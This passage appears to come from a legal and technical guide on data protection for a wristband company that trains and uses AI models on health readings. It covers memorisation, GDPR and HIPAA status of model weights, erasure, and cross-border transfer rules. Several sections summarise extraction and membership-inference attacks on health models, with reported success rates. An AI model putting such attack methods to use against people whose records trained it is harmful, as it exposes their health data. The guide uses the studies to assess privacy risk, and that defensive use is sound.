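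If 6,000 German wearers volunteer, the company could still use anonymous statistics to check whether they sleep better than the other 14,000. It could compare average sleep for each age group, with noise added, without putting the non-volunteers' records into the training set. The company would need a legal ground for calculating the averages, and section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which covers statistics as well as research, arguably provides one.

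## Whether a trained model still contains personal data

Suppose the company fine-tunes a sleep-coaching model on the readings of 6,000 German volunteers and then deletes the training set. It still has the model, and the readings have shaped its parameters. Regulators disagree about whether those parameters can be personal data. If they can, a volunteer may have a right to have her readings removed from the model as well as from the company's files.

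### How a model retains examples

Training software gives the model part of a record, has it predict the next part, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Most of what a model learns this way is general. For example, thousands of records may show that late exercise delays sleep, and they all change the parameters in a similar way. When a record is unusual, few or no others share its pattern, so the model can reduce its error on that record only by fitting it individually, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation is more likely when the training set is small, the model is large, or training repeats the same records many times.

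An extraction test checks whether someone can recover a training example from a model. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies a standard definition to patient records. A passage is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the preceding part of the record and made to choose the most likely next item at each step. Membership inference reveals only whether someone's data were in the training set, but for the hospital's 5,000 wearers, that would show that the person had been a patient.

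A model can correctly continue a person's record without having memorised it. If a wearer has slept seven hours a night for a year, any good model will predict seven hours for the next night. Researchers therefore run the same test on people whose records were not in the training set and compare the results. They can also add a "canary", a random label that a model could reliably reproduce only by memorising it, to the training data.

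### What tests on health data have found

The most worrying extraction results come from text. Li, Qian and colleagues (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025) fine-tuned language models on 10,000 hospital inpatient records to help with diagnosis. The models regenerated 3,192 items of PHI from those records. The researchers also read 200 outputs themselves and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details.

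Models trained on coded hospital records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results without any prose, have leaked much less. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained one on the records of 228,508 patients. Given up to 400 items from a record, it predicted the next 100 at most 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients in the training set than for others. The researchers also prompted it with the start of records from people with depression, each just long enough to match only one patient. It produced the depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training set and 16.8% for others.

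The researchers' canary test detected weak memorisation. They gave each patient a random label, A or B, and measured how well the model recovered it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.549. A second model, deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, scored 1.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tried membership inference on a similar model and found no statistically significant difference between people in and outside the training set. In another test, given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. It may have memorized one patient's record or learned a general pattern. To tell which, the researchers suggest changing a detail such as age and checking whether the prediction disappears.

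Models trained on body signals have proved easier to attack. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues attacked encoders trained on public collections of heart recordings (*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, 2026). Johansson, Olsson and colleagues attacked models that forecast brain-wave recordings, or EEGs (*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, 2025). In both studies, the attacker already had recordings of the targeted person.

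| Training data | What else the attacker had | Participants found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs from 15 people | One score per recording | 80% | 1% |
| ECGs from 15 people | The encoder's full output | 100% | 1% |
| ECGs from about 140 people | One score per recording | 14% | 1% |
| ECGs from about 140 people | The encoder's full output | 26% | 1% |
| EEGs from 20 people | Forecasts, and comparison models that could include the same people | 100% | 0% |
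| EEGs from 20 people | Forecasts, and comparison models trained only on other people | 42% | 0% |

These results come from one type of encoder and one type of forecasting model, and other types often leaked less. Wang and colleagues took their outsiders from different ECG collections, so the attack may partly have detected the recording equipment instead of the person. The groups were also too small to measure a 1% false-positive rate precisely, and the 0% in the EEG study means no false alarms among 20 outsiders.

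Even a modest success rate can expose someone the attacker already suspects is in the training data. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a worker's heart recordings were in a hospital's training set. If the attack correctly flags 26% of participants and wrongly flags 1% of others, a positive result would be correct about 96% of the time.

### How far the results apply to wristband readings

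A language model fine-tuned on daily figures receives them as text, so in principle it can memorise a row of numbers just as it can a sentence. Six sleep figures reveal little to someone who does not know whose they are, unlike a sentence containing a name and a diagnosis. The greater danger is that an attacker who has one month of a wearer's record could prompt the model for the next month's figures.

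Membership inference carries over better, because each wearer contributes a long series of readings. In one of Johansson and colleagues' tests, an attack identified 7% of EEG segments as training data at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but identified all of the people when it combined each person's segments. The wristband's daily figures are much coarser than an EEG. The researchers also tested hourly household electricity use, which is closer in detail to the wristband data. Their best attacks found 73% of participating households in the stronger setting and 13% in the weaker one. Their success rate fell as they added households.

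Plan (b) has thousands of participants, which helps, but the model would be large relative to the data. Stibbe and colleagues' main model had about six items of training data for every parameter. The company's 6,000 volunteers would supply about 26 million values, so if the company adjusted all the parameters of a four-billion-parameter model, there would be roughly 150 parameters for every value. The model would have ample capacity to memorise the data, though this does not show that it would do so. The company could reduce the risk by adjusting only a small set of parameters, stopping training early and using differential privacy.

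### The Hamburg regulator's view

The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that a language model contains no personal data. Software splits text into tokens, most of them shorter than a word, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model keeps only numbers that represent how such fragments relate to each other. The authority contrasts these with an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which the CJEU has treated as personal data because it points to a particular person or a person's property. On this view, a model that names someone has generated the name anew rather than retrieved it.

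The authority acknowledges that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but it doubts that attacks to extract this data are a realistic means of identification. Its reasons are that the attacks require expertise and money, that the attacker needs the original data to confirm the result, and that the attack may be a crime in Germany.

The argument about fragments is not enough to establish that a model holds no personal data, since a compressed file also contains no readable names and can still hold personal data. The argument about effort is stronger when the attacker is a stranger and the model was trained on much of the internet, but it is weak for the wristband company, which has both the model and the wearers' original readings and is entitled to compare them.

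### The EDPB's test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted five months later, rejects any general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if it looks nothing like the original. A model that someone has built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. For other models, regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of the following are very unlikely for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

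- extracting that person's data directly from the model;
- obtaining them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

A company that claims its model contains no personal data has to supply the evidence. Regulators will look at how it chose and reduced the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks, including extraction and membership inference. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. If the company's documents do not show that it took effective measures, the regulator can find that it failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

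This test follows the GDPR's definition more closely than Hamburg's does, but it is hard to apply. The EDPB gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and it acknowledges that a model's resistance to attacks in testing is evidence only about those attacks. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls the EDPB's test a high bar for developers. A small company could pay for a thorough audit and still not know whether its regulator would accept the result.

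*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts people are likely to enter in each application. An app that lets wearers choose from ten fixed questions about their own sleep would then carry less risk than an open chatbot running the same model. This reasoning holds for use through the app, but a thief who copied the model could enter any prompt, so the EDPB requires companies to consider direct access to the model too.

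### Rulings and guidance since the Opinion

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said in July that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and opened a consultation on how to address this. That is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg data protection authority's view that the models contain no personal data.

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite results in copyright cases about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, even though the models held them only as probabilities, because users could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling decides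 what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning undermines the argument about fragments.

The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on model parameters. Its September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* suggests that a model could be personal data for one company and not for another. For example, the wristband company could test the sleep coach against the original readings, while a buyer without any readings might have no realistic way to identify anyone. The Council also assumes in its October 2026 text on leftover sensitive data that a model can hold personal data.

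The company should treat the sleep coach as containing personal data until its own tests give good evidence that it doesn't. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* describes the legal significance of memorisation as an open question, but notes that an answer about an identifiable person can be personal data even if it is false. The company therefore has duties over the coach's answers whether or not its parameters contain personal data.

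### When a German wearer withdraws consent or makes a request

When a volunteer withdraws consent, the company must remove her readings from the training set and leave them out of later training runs. That is enough if the finished model is anonymous. Otherwise, the company is still storing her health data in the model without her consent, which was its only exception under Article 9. It must then remove her data from the model or stop using the model. A request for erasure under Article 17 would have the same result.

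Under Hamburg's paper, she would have much weaker rights. The paper says the model contains no personal data, so her rights would cover only the system's inputs and outputs. She could have the company delete her questions and the coach's answers, but she couldn't make it change the model.

If she asks for access under Article 15, the company must tell her how it used her readings and give her a copy of those it still holds. It cannot separate out her share of the parameters, because each parameter reflects many people's data. It could prompt the model with the beginning of her record and give her any output that reproduces the rest. The company normally has one month to respond to either type of request, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

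### Retraining, unlearning and filters

Retraining is the only one of the three methods that reliably removes a wearer's influence. It would be impractical for a company that had trained a large model from scratch, but the wristband company only fine-tuned one. It can go back to the original model, which never contained its wearers' readings, and repeat the fine-tuning without that wearer's data. It could also retrain monthly, which would remove about ten people at a time if 120 of the 6,000 volunteers withdrew over a year. The company could still retrain after deleting the training set, because it could rebuild the set from the daily figures in the remaining volunteers' accounts.

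Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is faster than retraining but much less dependable. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark, tested eight methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data. In another 2024 experiment, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, and compressing the models raised this to 83%. Companies often compress models this way to run them on phones.

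Training a model further on other data does not reliably remove what it has memorised. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content memorised in one stage of training remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks.

A filter blocks certain answers before they reach the user but does not change the model's parameters. It can lower the chance that an ordinary user will see someone's data, but the EDPB notes that it may not prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Filters that look for exact copies also miss close ones, so a filter set to block "6.9 hours" would let through "just under seven hours". A filter might also need to keep a copy of a former volunteer's readings to recognise them.

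France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes cost into account. It advised in 2025 that a developer should retrain if that is proportionate, and may otherwise rely on measures such as filters. Since fine-tuning a small model again is fairly cheap, the wristband company would struggle to argue that it is disproportionate. It can use a filter until the next training run is complete. The unfinished sentence in its consent request for plan (b) could therefore read:

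> Within one month, the company will replace any model trained on my readings with one trained without them, and delete the old one.

### If the company trained the model unlawfully

Suppose the company had ignored the consent rules and used all 20,000 German wearers' readings. A regulator could fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete the readings it had used unlawfully. If the company could not delete only those readings, the regulator could order it to delete the whole training set or the model, provided this was proportionate. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. Whether the model can lawfully be used afterwards depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data, and the Opinion sets out three scenarios.

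In the first case, a company unlawfully trains a model that still contains personal data, then uses the model itself. An order to delete the data would prevent their further use. Without such an order, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. The company is in a poor position if the data concern health, because it would need an Article 9 exception for the later use as well and has none.

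In the second scenario, the same model has a different user, such as a mattress maker that buys the sleep coach. The buyer is responsible for its own use and should check how the seller obtained the readings and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The check must be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater. A buyer would have little defence if it accepted a coach trained on thousands of people's sleep records without asking about consent.

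In the third scenario, the company anonymizes the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect its later use. New readings that wearers enter are still personal data, and the company needs a lawful basis for processing them.

The drawback of this last outcome is that a company could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep the benefit. The EDPB responds that the company must prove any claim of anonymity, and that regulators can still act against the original training. Hamburg is more generous to buyers. It holds developers responsible for unlawful training, but says the breach does not affect anyone's later use of a language model because, in its view, the model contains no personal data.

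### Is a model fine-tuned on PHI itself PHI?

HIPAA's rules do not mention model weights (parameters), and HHS does not appear to have said whether weights can be PHI. The question arises for the separate model that the company fine-tunes on the 5,000 patients' readings to alert the hospital's nurses. The company holds that model on the hospital's behalf, so the answer depends on whether the weights contain health information that someone could reasonably use to identify a patient.

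The argument that a trained model contains no personal data is persuasive for a simple formula, but less so for a language model that can produce parts of a patient's record. A vendor would argue that the model's weights describe patterns across thousands of patients, much as a published risk formula does, and that nobody can point to the number that represents one patient's pulse.

A hospital could reply that PHI is protected in any form or medium, so it is still protected in a model's weights. The explanatory text of HHS's proposed Security Rule gives this some support by referring to PHI in prediction models and algorithm data. That implies that a model can contain PHI, but not that every model trained on PHI does.

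Under the interpretation that best fits the definition of PHI, a model's status depends on what it reveals. The alert model should count as PHI if tests show that it can reproduce patients' records, but probably should not if they find no realistic way to identify anyone. The company could ask an expert to assess the model under HIPAA's expert determination method, using extraction and membership tests as evidence. The expert might approve it for the hospital's nurses but not for public release, where far more people could attack it. De-identifying the sensor readings before training would be simpler, if the hospital's agreement allows it.

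#### When the contract ends

If the alert model is PHI, the company must return or destroy it when the contract ends, where feasible, and keep no copies. Even if the company cannot separate the readings from the weights, it can delete the whole model, and the model's value does not make deletion infeasible. If destruction were infeasible, the company would have to keep protecting the PHI and could use it only for the purposes that prevented its destruction, so it could not put the model into a retail product.

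If the model is not PHI, HIPAA does not require the company to return it, and who keeps it depends on the contract. Many contracts cover only "data", so each side can argue that it should keep the model. The hospital should ensure that the agreement names the fine-tuned model and specifies who owns it, who may use it and when the company must delete it.

#### Whether anyone may sell it

If the weights are PHI, HIPAA's ban on selling PHI without patients' authorisation applies to them. HHS counts licences and leases as sales, so charging another hospital an annual fee for a copy of the weights would count as a sale. If a company instead keeps the model on its own server and charges for answers, the customer never receives the weights, so the ban would apply only to answers that contained PHI.

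If the weights are not PHI, the ban does not apply to them, but the company still needs to have trained the model lawfully. If it trained the model planning to sell it to other customers, the training would have violated HIPAA, even if the model retained no patient data.

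## Sending readings to a model in another country

For plan (a), the question-answering feature, a German wearer consents to the company sending her readings to a provider in the United States. That consent makes the use lawful, but to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the company must also use one of the routes listed in Chapter V of the GDPR. US law has no comparable rule covering all foreign countries, but it limits what the company may send to China and five other countries.

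### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must be met:

1. The sender is a controller or processor to which the GDPR applies for that use of the data.
2. It sends the data to a different controller or processor, or gives that party access to them.
3. The recipient is outside the European Economic Area, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

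When a German wearer's phone sends her readings to the company's server in the United States, there is no transfer in this sense, because she is neither a controller nor a processor and the company is collecting the readings directly from her. The transfer happens when the company passes the readings to the model provider, even if both companies' servers are in the same American city. The EDPB reaches the same conclusion about a foreign online shop that takes an order from a customer in Rome and uses a processor outside Europe.

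Chapter V would probably still apply if the company's app sent the readings straight from the phone to the provider. The EDPB treats the website's operator, not the visitor, as the sender of data collected through cookies, and an app maker that builds in a connection to a model is in much the same position.

Even if the model were in Frankfurt, the provider would still need a lawful way to send its answers back to the company, because the EDPB also counts it as a transfer when a processor in the EU returns data to a controller outside it. If the provider sent the answers only to the wearer's phone in Germany, and nobody outside Europe had access to them, there would probably be no transfer at that stage.

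A wearer who types her sleep scores into a US chatbot is not making a transfer under the GDPR. The regulation still applies to the chatbot's operator if it serves people in the EU, and the operator must consider the risk of foreign government access when it secures the data. Some US providers serve Europeans through an Irish subsidiary. If the subsidiary passes the scores to its American parent, that is a transfer, because companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors.

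It is less clear who the sender is when a user links her wristband account to a chatbot through a connector. She gives the instruction, but the wristband company makes the readings available, so the company should assume that Chapter V of the GDPR applies to it.

### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The July 2023 decision on the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. They certify each year to the US Department of Commerce that they follow the framework's privacy principles, and the FTC can act against companies that break this promise. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting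 Data Privacy Framework*).

The company should check that its provider is on the public list and that the certification is current. Even then, it is slightly uncertain whether the decision applies, because it covers data transferred from the EU, and these readings are already in the United States when the company passes them on. The EDPB's definition of a transfer suggests that this should not matter, but if the company also signs standard clauses, it does not have to rely on that argument.

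The CJEU struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It found that US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains. In October 2022 President Biden responded with an executive order that limited surveillance and led to the creation of the Data Protection Review Court, which handles Europeans' complaints about US intelligence agencies.

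#### *Latombe v Commission*

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior permission. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025 (T-553/23).

It held that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges did not call that court's independence into question. It also held that the safeguards in the text creating the review court mattered more than the type of legal instrument, so an act of Congress was not required. It found that judicial review after bulk collection was enough.

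Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Three challenge the findings just described, and the other concerns the US president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. The CJEU had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

#### The independence of the FTC

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. This creates another problem for the framework, because the European Commission's adequacy decision expressly noted that he could not. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 mentions of the FTC in the adequacy decision and argues that the EU treaties require independent oversight. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, wants the European Commission to withdraw the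 decision in an orderly way, and in August he told the IAPP that his legal team was drafting a new challenge.

Talus (2026), writing as chair of the EDPB, asked the Commission in the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that he saw no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and few complaints reach it. His argument addresses the practical concern better than the legal one, because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisory authority, however rarely wearers need its help.

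noyb extends the argument to the Data Protection Review Court, which belongs to the executive and rests on an order that the president can change. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, reject that conclusion. One point in their favour is that *Slaughter* concerned limits that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the executive itself set the limits protecting the review court's judges. But those limits could also disappear without a vote in Congress.

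*Latombe* may not settle any of this. The General Court assessed the Commission's decision as of July 2023, and the appeal is limited to points of law, so a new case would be a better place to raise the *Slaughter* argument.

#### What would fail if the framework fell

The adequacy decision remains binding until the Commission withdraws it or the CJEU annuls it, so the wristband company may rely on it for now. When the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield, it allowed no grace period. If it annulled this decision in the same way, a company that relied only on the framework would immediately have no lawful way to send prompts from Germany to the model.

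How well the other routes would work depends on why the CJEU annulled the framework. Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, said at the same conference that *Slaughter* mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and does not affect the other transfer tools. Standard clauses could therefore replace the framework fairly smoothly if the CJEU objected only to the FTC's loss of independence. But if it objected to bulk surveillance or to the review court, the clauses would also be open to challenge, because companies rely on the same US safeguards when they assess transfers under them.

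The company should sign the clauses now and build a switch that turns off the question feature for German wearers alone.

### Standard clauses and the transfer assessment

Standard contractual clauses are contract terms the European Commission has written for transfers to countries or companies not covered by an adequacy decision. The provider promises, among other things, to follow the company's instructions, report government requests for the readings where the law allows, and challenge requests that appear unlawful. Wearers can enforce many of these promises themselves.

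The Commission adopted the 2021 clauses for recipients whose processing is not subject to the GDPR, but the provider in plan (a) probably is subject to it. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was developing another set for this situation. The company should check which set is available when it signs. It could also ask a regulator to approve a contract of its own, which would take longer.

A contract does not bind a foreign government, so the company must also assess whether the recipient's national law would prevent the recipient from keeping its contractual promises. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) tell companies to suspend the transfer or add protective measures if the assessment finds a problem. If it is unclear whether a problematic law applies, a company may proceed without extra measures only if it can show and document why it has no reason to expect the law to be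 applied to its data.

Readings sent to a language model are hard to protect. Encryption protects a backup that the recipient only stores, but a model provider needs readable text to answer a question. The EDPB could not identify an effective technical measure for processors that need readable data in a country where the government has excessive access to it. Replacing names with codes can help if the list matching codes to names stays in Europe, but the wristband company keeps everything in the United States. The assessment for plan (a) therefore depends mainly on the current limits on US surveillance.

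#### TikTok's transfers to China

In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced a €530 million fine against TikTok over European users' data, which staff in China had been able to view remotely. TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses for this access. Its own assessment had found that China's laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence differed materially from EU standards. The regulator concluded that TikTok had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that the data received protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU.

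That accounted for €485 million of the fine. The other €45 million was for a privacy policy that did not name China or explain the remote access. The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it brought its processing into compliance within six months. TikTok said it would appeal.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's chatbot app to Apple and Google as unlawful content, because DeepSeek had not shown that it protected German users' data in China to the EU's standard. The wristband company would be unlikely to do better if it sent German users' health data in prompts to a model in China. It would face the same Chinese laws with more sensitive data, and the model provider would receive the text itself.

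### Explicit consent to the transfer

Article 49 allows a transfer without an adequacy decision or standard clauses if the person explicitly consents to it after hearing about the risks. This consent is separate from the one that permits the use of health data. The company's request for plan (a) names a US provider but does not mention any risks, so it would need to add something like this:

> The EU has not approved the protection that [provider] gives my readings. US authorities may be able to obtain them, and I may have fewer ways to object than I would in Germany.

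The EDPB interprets Article 49 narrowly, as a set of exceptions that should not become the normal way of transferring data. A single question from one wearer might qualify as an exception, but a permanent feature for thousands of wearers looks much more like normal practice. The company could argue that the consent exception, unlike the contract exception, is not limited to occasional transfers, but it would be taking a considerable risk. If it relies on consent at all, it should do so only during a short interruption.

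### HIPAA and processing abroad

HIPAA does not generally prohibit sending PHI abroad. According to HHS's guidance on cloud computing, a covered entity may use a host with servers outside the United States if it has a business associate agreement with the host and meets HIPAA's other requirements. Its risk analysis must consider the servers' location, because the risk of hacking and the chances of enforcing the agreement vary between countries. The wristband company could therefore send the hospital's prompts to a provider in Ireland if the hospital's agreement allowed it.

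Rules other than HIPAA often restrict sending health information abroad. Some state Medicaid programmes forbid their contractors to handle members' information outside the US. Private insurers that run Medicare plans have to tell the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) which offshore subcontractors handle members' PHI, and attest to the safeguards in place. Hospitals may pass such terms on to their suppliers, so the company has to check the hospital's other obligations as well as its own agreement with the hospital.

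Two states limit by law where health records can be stored. Florida requires health care providers that use certified electronic record systems to keep patient information in the continental United States, its territories or Canada. Texas has required electronic health records to stay in the United States or its territories since January 2026. If the hospital were in Florida and the Irish provider kept prompts for 30 days, the hospital would probably be breaking state law. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the provider stored nothing, because the Florida law concerns where information is stored.

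None of these rules covers the 35,000 retail customers, but the company still has to keep any promise it made to them about where their readings would stay.

### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

A national security rule applies to both groups of Americans. The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), 28 CFR part 202, restricts deals that give certain foreign parties access to large amounts of Americans' data. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and has applied in full since 6 October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026).

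The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts deals with "covered persons", including companies based in those countries, foreigners who mainly live there, and foreign companies at least half owned by those countries or other covered persons. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese company is therefore a covered person, even if its servers are in Frankfurt.

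#### Counting the wristband's wearers

Health data become "bulk" when the company gives the same foreign party access to data on more than 10,000 US persons in total over 12 months. The definition of health data includes vital signs, bodily functions and logs of exercise habits, so it covers the band's pulse, sleep and movement readings.

Under plan (b), the fine-tuning, if the company hired a Chinese cloud service to tune the model on all its US wearers' records, it would give the service access to data on 40,000 people, four times the threshold. The retail customers' records alone would exceed the threshold, but the records of the hospital's 5,000 patients alone would not.

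Plan (a) could exceed the threshold gradually. Suppose 900 American wearers try the question feature for the first time each month, and a Chinese provider answers their questions. The total would be 9,900 people after 11 months and 10,800 after 12. Sending less data about each person makes no difference, because the threshold is based on the number of people. Any US citizens among the German wearers count too, since the rule protects US citizens wherever they live.

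Removing names does not help the company stay below the threshold either, because the rule covers bulk data even if they are anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted. The Justice Department is concerned that a foreign government could use modern computing to identify people by combining such data with other files. HIPAA would let the hospital sell properly de-identified readings to anyone, but if a data company pooled readings from more than 10,000 people across several hospitals, this rule would forbid it to sell them to a Chinese buyer. An average for the whole group would be safer, because the rule excludes data that do not relate to an individual.

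#### Banned and restricted deals

The rule bans data brokerage with covered persons, which includes selling them bulk data or licensing access to it. The company may enter vendor, employment or investment agreements with them only if it meets federal security requirements. The company must also run a compliance programme and have it audited.

Paying a Chinese provider to answer questions would be a vendor agreement. The security requirements aim to stop covered persons from seeing data that are identifiable, linkable to a person or unencrypted, but the provider has to read each prompt to answer it. The company would have to alter the readings so that nobody could link them to a wearer, and even then the wearer's question might identify her. If the company let the provider train on the prompts in return for a lower price, the deal would look like data brokerage, and no security measures would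 make it lawful.

A seller may sell bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country, but the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern or a covered person. The seller must report known or suspected violations within 14 days.

Unpaid academic exchanges can fall outside the ban on data brokerage, as in the rule's example of an American researcher who shares genetic and similar data with a co-author in a country of concern. Universities may still be stricter. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that UCLA is introducing a review of data sharing with certain countries.

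### A Chinese service and downloaded Chinese weights

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their models, so the company can download one of these models and run it on its own servers without sending any data to China. The bulk data rule applies when a covered person gets access to Americans' data, and here the developer receives none.

| Where the model runs | German wearers' readings | US wearers' readings |
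|---|---|---|
| A US provider's service | Transfer, under the framework or standard clauses | The bulk data rule does not normally apply |
| A Chinese provider's service | Transfer, with an assessment that the company would probably fail | Restricted once they concern more than 10,000 people |
| Chinese weights on the company's own servers | No transfer to a model provider | No access by a covered person |
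| Chinese weights on a US cloud service | Transfer to the cloud service | The bulk data rule does not normally apply |

Running the weights locally removes the legal problem of sending readings to China, but the company still has to secure the system. The weights cannot send data by themselves, but the software that comes with them can, and so can a model with internet access. The company should inspect the software and block outgoing connections that the feature does not need. It should also test the model's health answers, because local hosting does not make them accurate.

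The company loses this advantage if it hires the Chinese developer's engineers to fix a fault and gives them access to the server. That would be a transfer of the German readings under the GDPR and, for the American readings, a vendor agreement under the bulk data rule.

Under the bulk data rule, a US branch of a Chinese company is a foreign person, but a Chinese company's subsidiary organised under US law is a US person, and it is not a covered person unless the attorney general designates it as one. The wristband company could therefore lawfully hire such a subsidiary, but it should ask whether staff in China can access the readings. If they can, the subsidiary may be breaking the rule, and so may a customer that arranged the deal to get around it.

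### Remote staff, exported weights and coded readings

#### Remote access by staff

According to the EDPB, letting an outside support company in India view German readings on a screen counts as a transfer, even if the readings never leave the server. It is not a transfer when a company's own employee opens the same records during a business trip, because the employee is part of the company.

Many arrangements fall between these examples. An engineer might live in India permanently and work only for the wristband company, but as a freelancer or through a local payroll firm. The EDPB's reasoning depends on whether the engineer is a separate controller or processor, which may not be clear from the contract. The company should treat the engineer's access to the readings as a transfer unless the engineer clearly works as part of its own staff.

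The bulk data rule does not have this exception for employees. Someone who lives mainly in China is normally a covered person, even if the company employs her directly. The rule counts the ability to read data as access, so even an unused login to a database of 40,000 wearers is enough to make her employment a restricted transaction.

#### Weights as exported data

If a trained model contains personal data, sending its weights to a foreign buyer is a transfer under the GDPR. The Hamburg regulator's view would exempt every language model from the transfer rules in Chapter V, while the EDPB's test could cover a sleep coach model that repeats parts of its training records. It is also unclear whether publishing the weights online is a transfer. In *Lindqvist*, the CJEU held that putting data on a website with a host in the EU was not a transfer to every country where people could read it, but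 it decided that case in 2003, under the law that the GDPR replaced.

An example in the bulk data rule is close to plan (b). A US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data and licenses it to customers that include its parent. If the subsidiary knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reveal the training data, the licence is banned data brokerage. The wristband company should finish its extraction tests before it licenses the coach to anyone in a country of concern. The example leaves open how much data a model must be able to reveal for the ban to apply. If tests recovered 12 people's records from a model trained on 40,000, the company could argue that it had not given access to bulk data, but the Justice Department might reply that the tests had found only some of the records the model could reveal.

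#### Pseudonymised readings after *EDPS v SRB*

Suppose the company sends coded sleep records from its German wearers to an independent university in Boston and keeps the list of names. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the records may be anonymous for the university while remaining personal data for the company. The CJEU does not appear to have decided whether sending them is a transfer of personal data under Chapter V.

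The university could argue that Chapter V of the GDPR does not apply, because the chapter exists to protect people after their data leave Europe, and a recipient that cannot identify anyone poses little danger to them. But the company is the one that has to comply with Chapter V, and it can identify every wearer in the file, which suggests that the chapter does apply. The CJEU also took the sender's perspective when it ruled on the duty to name recipients, although that duty applies when a company collects data, not when it sends them abroad.

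It seems safer to judge whether the records are personal data from the sender's side, especially because a foreign authority might be able to match them to other data even if the university could not. The company should sign standard clauses with the university and make sure the university cannot access the list of names. Under plan (a), the prompts remain personal data for the provider, so this question does not arise.
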